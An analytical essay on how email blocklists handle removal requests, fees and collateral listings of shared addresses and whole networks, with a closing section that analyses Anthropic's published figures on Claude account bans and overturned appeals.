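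The code recommends publishing the expiry policy only in general terms, since abusers can exploit one that is too explicit. Even "no expiration is performed" is an acceptable policy if the operator states it. NordSpam has roughly that policy. It keeps entries until the network's owner reports a fix, although it may recheck old ones at random.

### How a sender should be able to ask

A listed sender should have a private way to request removal, at minimum through a web page. Lewis and Sergeant do not give a reason, but a company whose server has been hacked would presumably rather not discuss it on a public forum. The operator must not use its own list to filter these requests, because that would block mail from the people who most need to write. If a mailbox gets too much spam to go unfiltered, the operator should choose a filter with as few false positives as possible.

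The operator should reply within two days and must reply within seven, unless it has already told the sender that further discussion will not lead to removal. A list without automatic removal should have more than one administrator, so that senders do not stay blocked because one is on holiday. Seven days is a long time for a business whose invoices are bouncing, and a sender who gets no reply by then has nobody to complain to.

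The conditions for removal should relate to the reasons for listing. A server listed as an open relay, which forwards mail for anyone, should be removed from the list once its owner closes the relay. Without this rule, a blocklist operator could list a server for one fault and refuse to remove it until the owner met an unrelated demand.

### Clearing up after a faulty detector

Most of these rules are designed for one sender disputing one entry. But corrupted data or a badly malfunctioning detector can produce many false listings at once, and waiting for each victim to appeal then makes little sense. The code advises operators to disconnect the suspect component, delete even slightly doubtful entries in bulk, and announce the problem on their website. Lewis and Sergeant describe a popular list, which they do not name, whose operators had repeatedly done this, deleting every entry the faulty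 mechanism had generated and publishing a short account of what went wrong.

A bulk deletion takes some real spammers off the blocklist, but a working detector can list them again. The deletion also removes senders who never found out why their mail was failing.

An incident at Spamhaus shows another advantage, though the account is second-hand. According to Suped's *troubleshooting unexpected spamhaus css listings and delisting confirmation email issues*, a temporary database fault increased the number of CSS listings, which were later cleared. At the same time, many people who asked for removal received their confirmation emails late or not at all, probably because so many innocent senders were using the ordinary removal route at once.

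### Removal without proof

Lewis and Sergeant argue that many blocklists do better with a "no questions asked" removal policy than by demanding proof that the problem is fixed, even though anyone who asks for removal may be lying. Under this policy, often called self-service removal, the operator deletes the entry as soon as someone asks and relists the address if it detects abuse again.

The argument depends on catching repeat spammers quickly. If a spammer gets an address removed and resumes sending, the next message to a spam trap puts the address back on the list, so the false request gains the spammer only a short time. Adding or removing a few addresses also barely changes how much spam a large list stops. An honest sender gets its mail moving at once instead of waiting for an employee to read its explanation. Lewis and Sergeant expect fewer quarrels, because a sender who can remove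 a wrong entry in a minute has less reason to start a public fight or call a lawyer.

Frank Gadegast, who ran a similar blocklist, reported similar experience in a message quoted in *Policy disallowing spam from RIPE blocks* (Ramasubramanian, 2011). According to Gadegast's statistics, a given address usually sent spam for only a couple of days, and the system caught new outbreaks quickly enough. The list dropped single addresses after a week and larger blocks, which staff added by hand, after three months. Anyone could remove an entry sooner with one click. This is an operator's own assessment, without published numbers, but it fits the code's reasoning.

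Tornevall introduced penalties in September 2016 because a few site owners abused the removal process by requesting removal every time they were relisted. Each removal of the same address now takes longer than the last. The code suggests similar defences, including limits on the number of requests, longer lockouts and a fresh scan of the machine.

Spamhaus decides some removals from its CSS blocklist automatically and leaves others to staff. Miller (2022), in *View, request and manage IP & Domain removals from the Customer Portal*, explains that Spamhaus refuses automatic removal to addresses it has had to relist frequently. A request for one of these addresses opens a ticket, and the removals team discusses the problem with the sender before deciding. This seems a sensible use of staff time, since staff don't have to handle most one-off mistakes.

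Self-service removal works less well for a sender whose innocent behaviour keeps looking like abuse, because it removes the listing without correcting the faulty inference behind it. Spamhaus warns that a company with mail servers behind a load balancer, a device that spreads traffic among several machines, can appear to be infected with malware. Fixing this may require an engineering redesign. Until then, the company can remove itself and be listed again, and each relisting makes it look more like a repeat offender.

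### Four lists compared

Current removal procedures differ widely, even within Spamhaus. Its SBL list covers known spam operations, their services and other security threats. SpamCop, now owned by Cisco, lists addresses from which its users report spam. UCEPROTECT runs three lists, one for individual addresses and two for progressively larger networks. For UCEPROTECT, the table covers only the first list and relies on *UCEPROTECT blacklist removal* by Chenard, who checked the operator's own pages in July 2026.

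| List | Who may ask | What the sender must show | When the entry goes | Removal fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamhaus SBL | The internet provider responsible for the address | How the problem was solved | No published time | None |
| Spamhaus CSS | Whoever controls the address | A statement of the steps taken | Quickly on request, within limits, or usually 3 days after the last detection | None |
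| SpamCop | No request needed | Nothing | 24 to 48 hours after the last report | None |
| UCEPROTECT Level 1 | No request needed for free expiry | Nothing | 7 days after the last detected abuse, or sooner for a fee | Optional |

The SBL is the hardest of these to leave. Palisade, an email security company, notes that Spamhaus' staff research and add its entries by hand. They can't count on a detector to catch a delisted spammer within the hour, so before removing an entry they want assurance from the provider, which can disconnect the customer responsible. Spamhaus says the provider must confirm that the problem is solved and explain how.

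In a severe case, giving the assurance disrupts the owner's network. InterLIR (2023), a company that trades in internet addresses, writes that the SBL may list a whole block of 256 addresses tied to a spam organisation. The owner must then stop announcing the block to other networks, in effect taking it offline, before asking for removal. By comparison, the form for automatic removal requires a name, an email address and a short account of the fix.

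The restriction on who may request removal can leave a customer who has done nothing wrong unable to get an address delisted. In a question on Amazon's support forum, *spamhaus sbl removal request*, a customer described rebuilding a mail server on Amazon's cloud and receiving a new IP address that was already on the SBL. The customer's domain had sent mail for years, but only Amazon could request removal, and the customer could not find a form to ask it to. An SBL listing also prevents the sender from requesting removal from Spamhaus' other lists until the provider resolves the SBL listing.

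The code permits operators to limit who may request removal but advises against it for most lists, because checking every requester's authority takes too much work to be practical. Spamhaus avoids much of that work by dealing only with providers. How long the sender waits then depends on how quickly the provider's abuse team acts, and Spamhaus does not publish its own processing time.

SpamCop, by contrast, has largely replaced removal requests with a timer. It compares reports about an address with a sample of all the mail that address sends. Ongage, an email marketing company, explains that the newest reports count four times as much as those 48 hours old, with a sliding scale in between. A listing therefore weakens unless new reports arrive. rackAID's *SpamCop Blacklist Removal* adds that SpamCop no longer offers "express" removal and that staff can no longer shorten the timer. One message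 to a spam trap restarts the timer.

A wrongly listed sender therefore has nobody to persuade, but usually waits only a day or two for removal. SpamCop describes its list as aggressive, admits that it "often errs on the side of blocking mail", and advises administrators to tag or divert suspect messages instead of rejecting them. If they follow the advice, a mistaken listing does much less harm, because the recipient can still find the message.

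The table leaves out the PBL, Spamhaus' list of address ranges that should not send mail directly. A sender on this list has no abuse to fix. According to IPXO, which leases internet addresses, the holder of a single address can fill in an exclusion form, while requests for a larger range have to go through the provider.

### Paying to leave

Operators may charge administrators to use a list, but under the code they must not charge listed senders for removal or for "faster handling", or ask them to donate to charity instead. Lewis and Sergeant write that such payments come "perilously close to notions of extortion". They think even unjustified accusations of extortion harm the reputation of blocklists in general. Removal fees also give operators a financial incentive to list more people. Virus Bulletin's *New RFC describes best practices for running DNS-based lists* (2012) called the advice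 to avoid lists that charge for removal perhaps the most controversial part of the code.

M3AAWG "strongly discourages" removal fees but accepts that a sender in an emergency may decide to pay. It points out that a sender who pays without finding the cause of the listing will soon be listed again and may face another fee.

UCEPROTECT is the main current example. Its entries expire free of charge seven days after the last abuse it detects, but it sells express removal to those who want to be removed sooner. The fee is higher when the entry covers a whole network. InMotion Hosting's *UCEPROTECT RBL Email Scam* gives a starting price of about $100. In a reply in *listed in UCEProtect level 3 blacklist*, Tim (2016) quotes Saeed Osali, a network operator who reported a price of roughly 500 euros to remove a provider's entire address space. UCEPROTECT refuses express removal to the worst spam sources.

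In March 2021, members of a mailing list run by RIPE, which manages internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions, argued over whether this breaks the code. One critic said that listing on a large scale and then asking for money was like extortion. Esa Laitinen replied that UCEPROTECT does not charge for removal, because every entry expires by itself, and accused the critics of "spreading lies".

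On any ordinary reading, UCEPROTECT breaks the code by charging for express removal. The code forbids charging for faster removal as well as for removal itself. Laitinen was right that nobody has to pay, but free removal after seven days does not make the fee much less coercive for a company that needs its mail this week.

Bukauskas (2021) made a more serious allegation in the same discussion. Bukauskas had started the payment process to see how UCEPROTECT's exemption scheme worked, then closed the browser at the payment page without entering card details. UCEPROTECT then listed the address of Bukauskas' home connection, giving "payment attempts with invalid credit cards" as the reason. The home provider already blocked outgoing mail. This is one person's account, supported by a screenshot. If it is accurate, the listing had nothing to do with spam, and the code would allow it only if UCEPROTECT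 had published failed payments as a ground for listing. Chenard's summary of UCEPROTECT's published grounds includes attacks on its servers but not abandoned payments.

SORBS, once a well-known blocklist, also had a removal procedure that involved a donation. useboring's *How to Get Delisted from Email Blacklists* describes it as faster than the free procedure, which could be slow. The guide still directs readers to the SORBS website, but the list's owner, the security company Proofpoint, shut it down in June 2024. SORBS had kept operating for twelve years after the code advised administrators to avoid lists that took such payments.

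### Whether administrators drop the lists that break the code

Hosting companies say UCEPROTECT has little influence. Worldstream's *why we ignore uceprotect listings* (2024) calls the effect on its customers negligible and tells them to ignore the list, whose fees it considers unethical. Contabo's *Why is My IP Address Blacklisted by UCEPROTECT?* reports that big mail providers such as Gmail, Hotmail and Yahoo do not use it. InMotion Hosting checked its own mail servers and found no effect on delivery.

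These companies are not neutral, because UCEPROTECT lists their networks and they want customers to stop complaining. Osali claimed the opposite in 2016, that Yahoo, AOL and Microsoft were all using the list, but gave no evidence. Chenard, who sells a product meant to keep senders off blocklists and so has no reason to play down the danger, describes UCEPROTECT's users as mostly people who run their own mail servers. Many of them treat a listing as one signal in a score rather than rejecting mail outright. The hosting companies are probably right about the large providers, though a small company's own server may still reject a message.

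It is less clear that the fees caused this. UCEPROTECT's broader lists cover entire networks, including many innocent senders, and an administrator might avoid them for that reason, regardless of the fees. M3AAWG observes that lists with reasonable, consistently applied policies tend to be the most widely used. This could mean that administrators reward good practice, or that accurate lists attract more users and also have the staff to handle removals well.

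UCEPROTECT seems to follow the code reasonably well on publishing its criteria and on expiry. Chenard quotes the listing criteria from UCEPROTECT's website in some detail, down to the seven-day period for counting abuse. InMotion Hosting, citing the email security company TitanHQ, therefore goes too far when it writes that the criteria are not public.

Administrators have shown less interest in the rules about evidence. Spamhaus never charges for removal, and its commercial arm, which sells access to the data, leaves listing decisions to the separate Spamhaus Project. But Spamhaus has become one of the largest operators even though senders on its CSS list cannot see the messages that led to their listing. Administrators mainly need the list they choose to stop spam without losing much wanted mail. Listed senders, who need to see the evidence against them, have no say in that choice.

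UCEPROTECT's operator has relied on the same division of responsibility. When network engineers complained in 2009 that mail servers were blocking whole networks because of its list, Wolfhausen (2009) answered in *UCEProtect Level 3*, "We can't be responsible for what our users are doing." Lewis and Sergeant would agree that the administrator is responsible for the blocking, but they would not accept this as a defence of the fee, which the operator sets.

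A list can also collect fees without blocking much mail. Many people discover a listing through a website that checks an address against dozens of blocklists at once. The result can look alarming even if no important mail server uses the list, and someone who panics may pay to make the warning disappear. For this reason, Ramasubramanian proposed in the 2021 RIPE discussion (*UCEPROTECT DNSBL possibly abusive practice and RIPEStat Blacklist entries widget*) that RIPE's own lookup tool show only lists that follow accepted good practice. In its help page *How do I get off UCEPROTECT?*, MxToolbox, one of the best-known lookup services, tells users to "NEVER PAY".

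## Blocked for a neighbour's spam: shared addresses and whole-network listings

Collateral listing means blocking innocent people because they share an address or a network with an abuser. UCEPROTECT's two broader lists do this by covering entire networks, which include many people who have never sent spam. Lists of single addresses can do the same by accident, because several people often use one internet address, at once or in turn.

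### How strangers come to share an address

Web hosting companies often put many customers' sites on one server at one address. If a hacker takes over one site and sends spam from it, a blocklist entry for that address affects every customer on the server. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) compared five public blocklists, compiled for firewalls rather than mail servers, with records of which websites use which addresses. Almost half of the listed addresses hosted a single domain, so blocking them would affect no other domains. Fewer than 10% hosted more than 100.

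Internet providers also use network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. A home router does this for one household, while mobile and broadband companies do it for hundreds or thousands of customers at a time. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) found that under 2% of active addresses carried more than 40% of traffic in IPv4, the older version of internet addressing. Heavy sharing is much rarer in IPv6, the newer version, except at some mobile providers.

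Most email users behind NAT don't notice a listing, because their mail provider's server delivers their messages from its own address. They are more likely to have trouble with websites that consult blocklists. One user had to solve puzzles to reach any site protected by Cloudflare, a large web security company, because a stranger behind the same address had been sending spam. Cloudflare advised the user to get a new address.

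Providers also reassign addresses. A two-month study, *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010), found that over 60% of machines kept one address throughout. Among those that changed address at regular intervals, the median interval was 24 hours. If a spammer's machine is in this second group, its blocklisted address may be assigned to someone else by the next day.

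### How many innocent people the lists catch

Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues (2020) measured both NAT and reassignment in *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse*. They collected 151 public blocklists, containing 2.2 million addresses in total, over 83 days in 2019 and 2020, then looked for signs that more than one person used a listed address.

To find addresses shared through NAT, the researchers used BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose programs reply to short test messages. Their crawler sent messages to every BitTorrent program it had seen at an address. If at least two replied at the same time with different identifiers, the researchers counted the address as shared. They found 2 million shared addresses this way, of which 29,700 were on a blocklist.

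To find reassigned addresses, they used 16 months of logs from RIPE Atlas, a project that places small measuring devices on volunteers' internet connections. They picked out 629 devices whose address changed at least about once a day. They assumed that providers also rotated the other addresses in the same blocks of 256, and found 22,700 blocklisted addresses in those blocks.

About 60% of the lists contained at least one shared address, and 53% contained at least one reassigned address. But shared and reassigned addresses together made up only about 2% of all listed addresses. The true share must be higher, because the method misses any address without BitTorrent users or a measuring device nearby.

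The paper's best-known result is that one listing can affect up to 78 users for up to 44 days. Both numbers are extremes. For 68.5% of the shared addresses, the crawler detected only two users, who may well have lived in the same home. Listings lasted three days on average for reassigned addresses and ten for shared ones. But the longer observation period was only 44 days, so some listings may have lasted longer.

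Ramanathan and colleagues inferred innocence from address sharing alone. If two people use an address and one sends spam, the other is probably blameless, though both computers could be infected. The researchers did not check what anyone behind a listed address had done, or whether anyone's traffic had been blocked.

They also surveyed 65 network operators, and 59% said they used blocklists to block traffic directly. Only 34 answered the questions about accuracy. Of these, 26 thought address reassignment made the lists less accurate, and 19 thought large-scale NAT did. One operator checked its own addresses against blocklists before giving them to new customers, a check that would have kept the architects' invoices from bouncing.

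In an older study, *Shades of Grey*, Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian judged messages instead of addresses. They monitored a large academic network for about ten days in June 2008 and recorded 1,074,508 delivered emails. SpamAssassin, a free filter that adds up points for signs of spam, classed roughly 80% of the emails as spam. The researchers then looked up the senders on four blocklists.

| List | Legitimate messages from listed addresses | Legitimate senders' addresses listed | Spam missed |
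|---|---|---|---|
| NJABL | 0.2% | 0.5% | 98.4% |
| Spamhaus | 0.6% | 5.2% | 36.3% |
| SpamCop | 2.3% | 13.6% | 34.9% |
| SORBS | 9.5% | 26.9% | 64.8% |

The second column of percentages is higher because just ten machines sent 80% of the legitimate mail. A list can therefore have a low error rate by message and still block a sizeable share of small senders.

SORBS even listed six Gmail servers. The researchers noticed that Yahoo and AOL added the user's own IP address to messages written on their websites, so a blocklist could list a single abuser. Gmail did not, so a blocklist could list only the shared server. The researchers suggested this as a possible reason for the listings but did not know the actual one.

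In this study, the researchers counted a message as legitimate if SpamAssassin passed it. They tested the filter on four mailboxes that people had sorted by hand. It wrongly flagged at most about 0.5% of the legitimate mail but missed around 5% of the spam. Because most of the mail on the network was spam, a 5% miss rate would mean that about a fifth of the messages counted as legitimate were really spam. If a blocklist caught those messages, they would be counted as false positives.

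The researchers considered this problem and found that the lists often agreed on real spam but rarely on these messages. That is reassuring, but the results for the better lists are still fragile. When the researchers made SpamAssassin slightly more lenient, raising its threshold from 5 points to 5.5, Spamhaus' error rate rose from 0.6% to 4.0%. The rate for SORBS rose only from 9.5% to 10.3%, so the finding against SORBS is much firmer.

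More recent work suggests that list operators try hard to avoid wrong entries. *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) tested lists against scans and attacks on three European networks, including a university with over 100,000 addresses. It concluded that the lists favour precision and leave much malicious traffic undetected. But precision here concerns addresses, and an address can be listed correctly even when most of the people using it have done nothing wrong.

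### SPEWS and the case for pressure

In the early 2000s, some blocklist operators started to list innocent customers deliberately. SPEWS, the Spam Prevention Early Warning System, was an anonymous group that listed both a spammer's addresses and those around them. Hansel (2002) defended the method in *Quick Comment as a NANOG lurker and SPEWS lurker*, a post to the mailing list of North American network operators. As Hansel described it, SPEWS widened the block in steps to get the attention of the spammer's provider, and could eventually block the whole provider.

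Hansel argued that a provider should not be able to host spammers on some addresses while serving respectable customers on others. This makes some sense, because a provider earns money from a spammer while the spam mostly harms strangers. The provider can easily ignore strangers' complaints, but its paying customers can threaten to leave. SPEWS's *Frequently Asked Questions, Comments and Answers* told blocked people who hated spam that they might be "collateral damage", and that they should educate their provider or switch to another.

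Switching providers takes time and money, and a customer who stays can do little except complain. SPEWS stated that only the administrators responsible for an address had the authority to fix the problem. It also warned that some networks used the list to refuse all traffic, not just email.

The provider could be fairly innocent too. Segal (2002), in *Spam. Again*, described a case at the Canadian network Futureway. A customer of one of Futureway's customers had hired someone to advertise a website by spam. Futureway cut off the site's single address, but SPEWS listed a range of 8,192 addresses.

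SPEWS had no formal appeal process. According to Hansel, a provider that had removed its spammers could post in a public newsgroup, "get flamed pretty bad, and eventually fall off the list". The later code of practice recommends roughly the opposite, a private removal request.

One person who replied to Hansel objected that a spammer could keep opening accounts at new providers, and SPEWS would then have to list more and more of the internet until the list was useless for filtering mail.

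### UCEPROTECT Level 3

SPEWS stopped updating its list in 2006. UCEPROTECT's Level 3 works on a similar principle but applies a formula. According to Intra2net's *Results for dnsbl-3.uceprotect.net* (2024), it lists every address in a network when more than 100 of them, and at least 0.2% of the total, are on the Level 1 list within seven days. A network of 100,000 addresses would qualify with 200 on Level 1, and Level 3 would then list the other 99,800 as well.

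Two reported cases do not fit this formula. *UCEPROTECT Scam*, by Sucuri, a security company that UCEPROTECT had listed, says UCEPROTECT listed 2,404,096 addresses of one hosting company over 937 alleged spam emails. Under the 0.2% rule, that listing would have required about 4,800 bad addresses, but 937 emails can have come from at most 937. Gok (2023), in *Non-Efficacious Use of UCEPROTECT RBL data in RIPEstat*, complained that UCEPROTECT had listed the whole network of Glide, a British carrier with more than 350,000 customers, over a single bad address.

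MxToolbox's *Recent Spikes on UCEPROTECT Level 3* (2021) mentions a "spamscore" for each network, averaged over seven days. UCEPROTECT had probably begun by then to count incidents instead of addresses, so one very active address could count many times. Such a change might also explain the rise in listed networks that MxToolbox saw early in 2021.

UCEPROTECT is open about the effects of its listings, which meets the code's requirement to disclose how broad a listing is. The monitoring service HetrixTools (2021) quotes UCEPROTECT's warning that Level 3 is for "HARDLINERS" and will probably harm innocent users if administrators use it to block mail. UCEPROTECT recommends adding 2 points to a message's spam score for a match, when 5 points mark the message as spam. In 2009 its technical director, Wolfhausen, suggested delaying mail from listed networks for at least two hours to see whether other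 blocklists also listed the sender.

An innocent sender would barely notice either measure. But UCEPROTECT's website also calls Level 3 a "boycottlist", in a passage that a customer quoted in *Why is Oracle Responsys listed level 3 at UceProtect*. A boycott puts pressure on a provider only if its customers lose something, so the list can hardly be both a mild warning and an effective boycott.

Some administrators did use the list to block mail. In *Is anyone else out there aware that the UCEProtect Level 3 email* (2009), the network operator D'Arcy Cain reported losing access to some places because of someone else on the same large upstream network, and called the list "too broad of a brush".

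In the 2021 RIPE discussion, in which Ramasubramanian took part, Vittorio Bertola of the software company Open-Xchange accepted that listing a whole provider may be justified if it tolerates abuse. But Bertola complained that the criteria were so weak that most big European hosting companies ended up on Level 3. Someone else pointed out that UCEPROTECT sold individual exemptions, at prices from 25 Swiss francs for one month to 90 for two years. Charging for exemptions is a problem in itself, and the exemptions also undermine the boycott, because a customer who has bought one has less reason to complain to the provider.

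### Whether providers changed

The best evidence for the pressure argument is the case of Interland, a web hosting company. According to Internet News' *When Spam Policing Gets Out of Control*, Interland had hosted almost 100 spam sites at one time or another, and anti-spam groups said it ignored their complaints. SPEWS then listed its entire address range, which cut off its 400,000 legitimate customers from every network that used the list. The listing "certainly got the attention of Interland officials", and SPEWS later removed it. Internet News did not report what Interland changed or whether less spam came from its network afterwards.

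Providers knew what SPEWS wanted. An employee of the hosting company Exodus asked how others dealt with such listings. In *Being blacklisted by Spews*, Rothschild (2002) advised closing the account of a customer who was spamming and posting the proof in a newsgroup. If the listing was unjustified, Exodus might have to avoid assigning the addresses to new customers until SPEWS removed the listing.

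Pressure had less obvious results at Telewest, a British cable company. The Register reported that other operators had blocked Telewest customers' posts to Usenet, a network of discussion groups, because spammers were relaying messages through badly configured home computers. Telewest promised to speed up its efforts and began scanning for such machines. MarkJ (2003) reported in *TW Blueyonder Gets Tough On SPAM* that the company announced tougher measures against email spam in November 2003. Nevertheless, SPEWS listed over 900,000 Telewest addresses in May 2005, according to a BBC figure cited by the legal news site Out-Law.

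Telewest answered that it was already contacting customers with infected computers and that cleaning them was "a time-consuming task" (MarkJ, 2005, *Nearly 1m Telewest IP's Blacklisted*). So the company had responded to earlier pressure, but the problem came back, partly because new viruses kept infecting customers' computers. Interland could have closed its spammers' accounts in a day, but Telewest had to persuade thousands of householders to repair their computers, and blocking their neighbours' mail would not have sped this up much.

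Broad blocking can also work without changing any provider's behaviour. AOL began refusing mail sent directly from home broadband addresses, with help from the broadband companies. In Internet News' *AOL Accused of Collateral Damage in Spam War*, AOL's spokesman said this had cut spam complaints by 90% in some instances. The policy also blocked mail from small businesses that ran mail servers on home connections. The figure is AOL's own and describes its best results, but no one has documented as direct a benefit for SPEWS.

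The clearest reaction to UCEPROTECT came from organisations that used or displayed its lists. MxToolbox noted in February 2021 that some companies were dropping UCEPROTECT because of the new listings. The monitoring service ShadowTrackr announced in *UCEPROTECT blacklists removed due to bad behavior* (2021) that it had removed the lists after many of its clients' systems appeared on them. RIPE's lookup tool had shown UCEPROTECT since before 2010, but its 2022 replacement covers ten blocklists and leaves UCEPROTECT out.

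These departures suggest that the tactic has a limit. Blocking more innocent people can put more pressure on providers, but it also makes the list less useful to the administrators whose blocking creates that pressure. Level 3 still exists. Intra2net's *Results for dnsbl-3.uceprotect.net* (2026) measured it this spring and found a 55% overlap with Spamhaus' combined list. Many of its matches are evidently real spam sources, and some of the rest may be too, since Spamhaus misses some spam.

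### Why proof of innocence does not help

Sucuri's listing included a Level 1 accusation that one of its addresses had scanned or attacked other machines. The company replied that this was impossible because the address only receives connections. If that is true, it should be enough to refute the accusation, since a Level 1 listing depends on what the address did. A Sucuri employee also had a private server on UCEPROTECT's lists, although its outgoing mail port was completely blocked. Proving that would not help against a Level 3 listing, because the formula for Level 3 depends on the network as a whole.

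UCEPROTECT does not dispute such people's innocence. On its lookup page, as quoted in the RIPE discussion, it asks who is responsible for the listing and answers "YOU ARE NOT!" It then tells them they have chosen a provider that does not act fast enough against abusers. The listing is correct under the code of practice because it meets the published criterion. Lewis and Sergeant see "nothing wrong" with collateral damage as long as the operator discloses it, since administrators may want such a list.

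An appeal would have to show that the operator miscounted or that the abuse has stopped. Most of the records needed to show this belong to the provider, whose inaction may have caused the listing. Someone behind a large NAT has much the same problem, because only the provider's logs can show which of a thousand customers sent the spam.

Administrators can reduce the harm without deciding who is innocent. Ramanathan and colleagues published the shared and reassigned addresses they found and suggested that spam filters use greylisting for them, which means temporarily rejecting a message and accepting it when the sending server tries again. For attacks that flood a site with traffic, they recommended blocking the listed addresses even though this also blocks innocent users.

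## Anthropic's account bans and its published appeal figures

Researchers had to estimate from outside how many innocent people share a blocklisted address. There is a better starting point for AI accounts, because Anthropic reports every six months on its Transparency Hub web page how many accounts it banned, how many appeals it received and how many bans it overturned. It released the first set of figures in February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and the second that August (Anthropic, 2025), followed by sets in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The last three columns of the table are calculated from the first three.

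| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 | 3.7 |

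In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months. Appeals rose nearly as fast, but the number of overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic overturned ten times as many bans in those six months as in the previous eighteen months.

### How a banned user appeals

Anthropic lists three grounds for banning an account: repeated violations of its Usage Policy, opening the account from a country it does not serve, and breaches of its Terms of Service. Users can be banned on the second or third ground even if their conversations were harmless. In February, PiunikaWeb (2026) collected complaints from subscribers to the $200-a-month Max plan who had lost their accounts without warning. Some had apparently lost them because they used Claude through other companies' software. One subscriber had used Claude to build a Mac app that tracked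 usage.

In October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported similar complaints from people who had passed an identity check with Russian documents. If Anthropic banned them for living in an unsupported country, some may have had good grounds to appeal, since a passport shows citizenship, not residence.

A banned user may not know which ground applies. No AI Lockout, a campaign site whose founder's father lost a Max account, quotes from the notice the father received. Anthropic wrote that an investigation of "suspicious signals associated with your account" indicated a violation of the Usage Policy, and pointed him to the appeal form. It did not specify the rule, the conduct or the signals. This is one family's report, but other users describe equally vague notices.

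Users must log in to reach the appeal form. This presumably stops strangers from appealing in someone else's name, but it could also shut out a user whose password a thief has changed. On the same screen, users of personal plans can export their data or delete the account without contacting the company.

The export may help a banned Claude user appeal, because they can reread old conversations and guess which one led to the ban. Senders on an email blocklist often can't do the same, because they can't see the messages that hit a spam trap. However, Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation, so the disputed conversation could be missing.

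Users who think a warning was a mistake have to email Anthropic, which is a separate process from appealing a ban. Anthropic warns customers who use Claude through its programming interface based on how much prohibited activity it detects across the whole account.

The individual appeal form works badly when Anthropic bans a whole organisation. In April 2026 it cut off about 60 accounts at the company Belo, with a vague message about its usage policy and a Google Form for appeals. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026), Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained publicly and got access back after 15 hours. The only apparent explanation was that the ban was a false positive. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the form or the publicity restored access. Other users told Molina they had been filling in the same form for months without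 success.

An employee of an agricultural technology company, alpinisme, described a similar ban in the Hacker News post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. According to the post, around 70 colleagues each received a suspension email with a link to a personal appeal. The employee searched recent conversations for a possible cause until messages from colleagues showed that the ban covered everyone. The colleagues might each have defended their own conduct to Anthropic, although the decision concerned their employer.

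Anthropic's help page now also covers people whose own accounts are in good standing but whose organisation the company has paused because of unusual activity. Their login screen names the organisation and offers a "Request a review" button. According to the page, replies to appeals are slower than normal.

### Why more appeals succeed

The overturn rate was between 3% and 4% in the first three periods, then rose to almost 11%. More bans would not by themselves change the rate. At the previous rate, 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 reversals, so the growth in appeals does not explain about 29,000 of the reversals.

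The number of reversals per 1,000 bans tripled, which suggests that the overturn rate did not rise only because people with hopeless cases stopped appealing. If only those appeals had disappeared, reversals per 1,000 bans would have stayed about the same. The small fall in the overturn rate in early 2025, however, is consistent with a change in who appealed, because a larger share of banned users appealed while reversals per ban barely changed.

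A backlog of appeals is also unlikely to explain the whole rise. Anthropic does not state whether the reversals in each period belong to appeals from the same period, so some of the 42,000 reversals may be for earlier appeals. But from July 2024 to December 2025, Anthropic received 123,000 appeals and granted 4,200. For a backlog to account for 29,000 extra reversals, about a quarter of the other appeals would have had to be still pending at the end of 2025 and then succeed.

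A third possibility is that Anthropic began to count different bans. In both 2025 editions, Anthropic described bans only for breaches of the Usage Policy. In the January 2026 edition, it added breaches of its terms of service and its supported regions policy. That edition covered the second half of 2025, when the overturn rate was still 3.3%, so the new wording alone did not raise the rate.

The mix of bans may still have changed afterwards. Anthropic was introducing identity checks by April 2026, according to the copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). A user can often disprove a mistake about identity or location with a document, but it may be unclear what someone meant by a question about malware. More bans over identity or location would therefore lead to more successful appeals, even if Anthropic made no more mistakes than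 before.

A few very large mistakes could have the same effect. If reviewers treated all other appeals as they had in late 2025, about 30,000 wrongly banned users who all appealed and won would account for the rise. It would take about 500 companies the size of Belo to reach that number, but one faulty detection rule applied to millions of accounts could wrongly ban that many users in a day.

Two other explanations remain, one unfavourable to the company and one favourable. Its detection may have become less accurate as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising errors or more willing to admit them. The published totals would look the same either way. Bans rose eightfold, so some increase in mistakes seems likely, but the figures can't show how much of the change it explains.

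### From overturned bans to wrongful bans

The ratios in the table show neither the false positive rate nor the share of bans that were wrong. In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom a test wrongly flags. Calculating it here would require the number of innocent Claude accounts, which Anthropic does not give on its Transparency Hub. Most people who ask about false positives probably want to know the share of bans that were wrong. The number of overturned bans does not settle that, because a wrongful ban is overturned only if the account's owner appeals and a reviewer agrees.

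Suppose that W is the number of wrongful bans, a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and r is the share of those appeals that succeed. Then

wrongful bans overturned = W × a × r

If every reversal corrected an error, the left side was 42,000 in the first half of 2026. Neither a nor r can exceed 1, so W was at least 42,000, or about one ban in 270.

Even this minimum assumes that every overturned ban was a mistake. Reviewers may have reopened some accounts whose owners really did break a rule, out of leniency or because they believed a lie, which would lower the minimum. On the other hand, Anthropic may have lifted some mistaken bans without an appeal and not counted them as overturned.

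Applying the 10.6% rate to all 11.4 million bans gives a much larger estimate of about 1.2 million wrongful bans. This assumes that people who did not appeal were wrongly banned as often as appellants won. In the formula, it means that wrongly banned users appeal at the same 3.5% rate as everyone else and that reviewers catch every error. Other assumptions give very different totals, as these illustrations show.

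| Share of wrongly banned users who appeal | Wrongful bans if every such appeal succeeds | Wrongful bans if half succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
| 10% | 420,000 | 840,000 |
| 50% | 84,000 | 168,000 |

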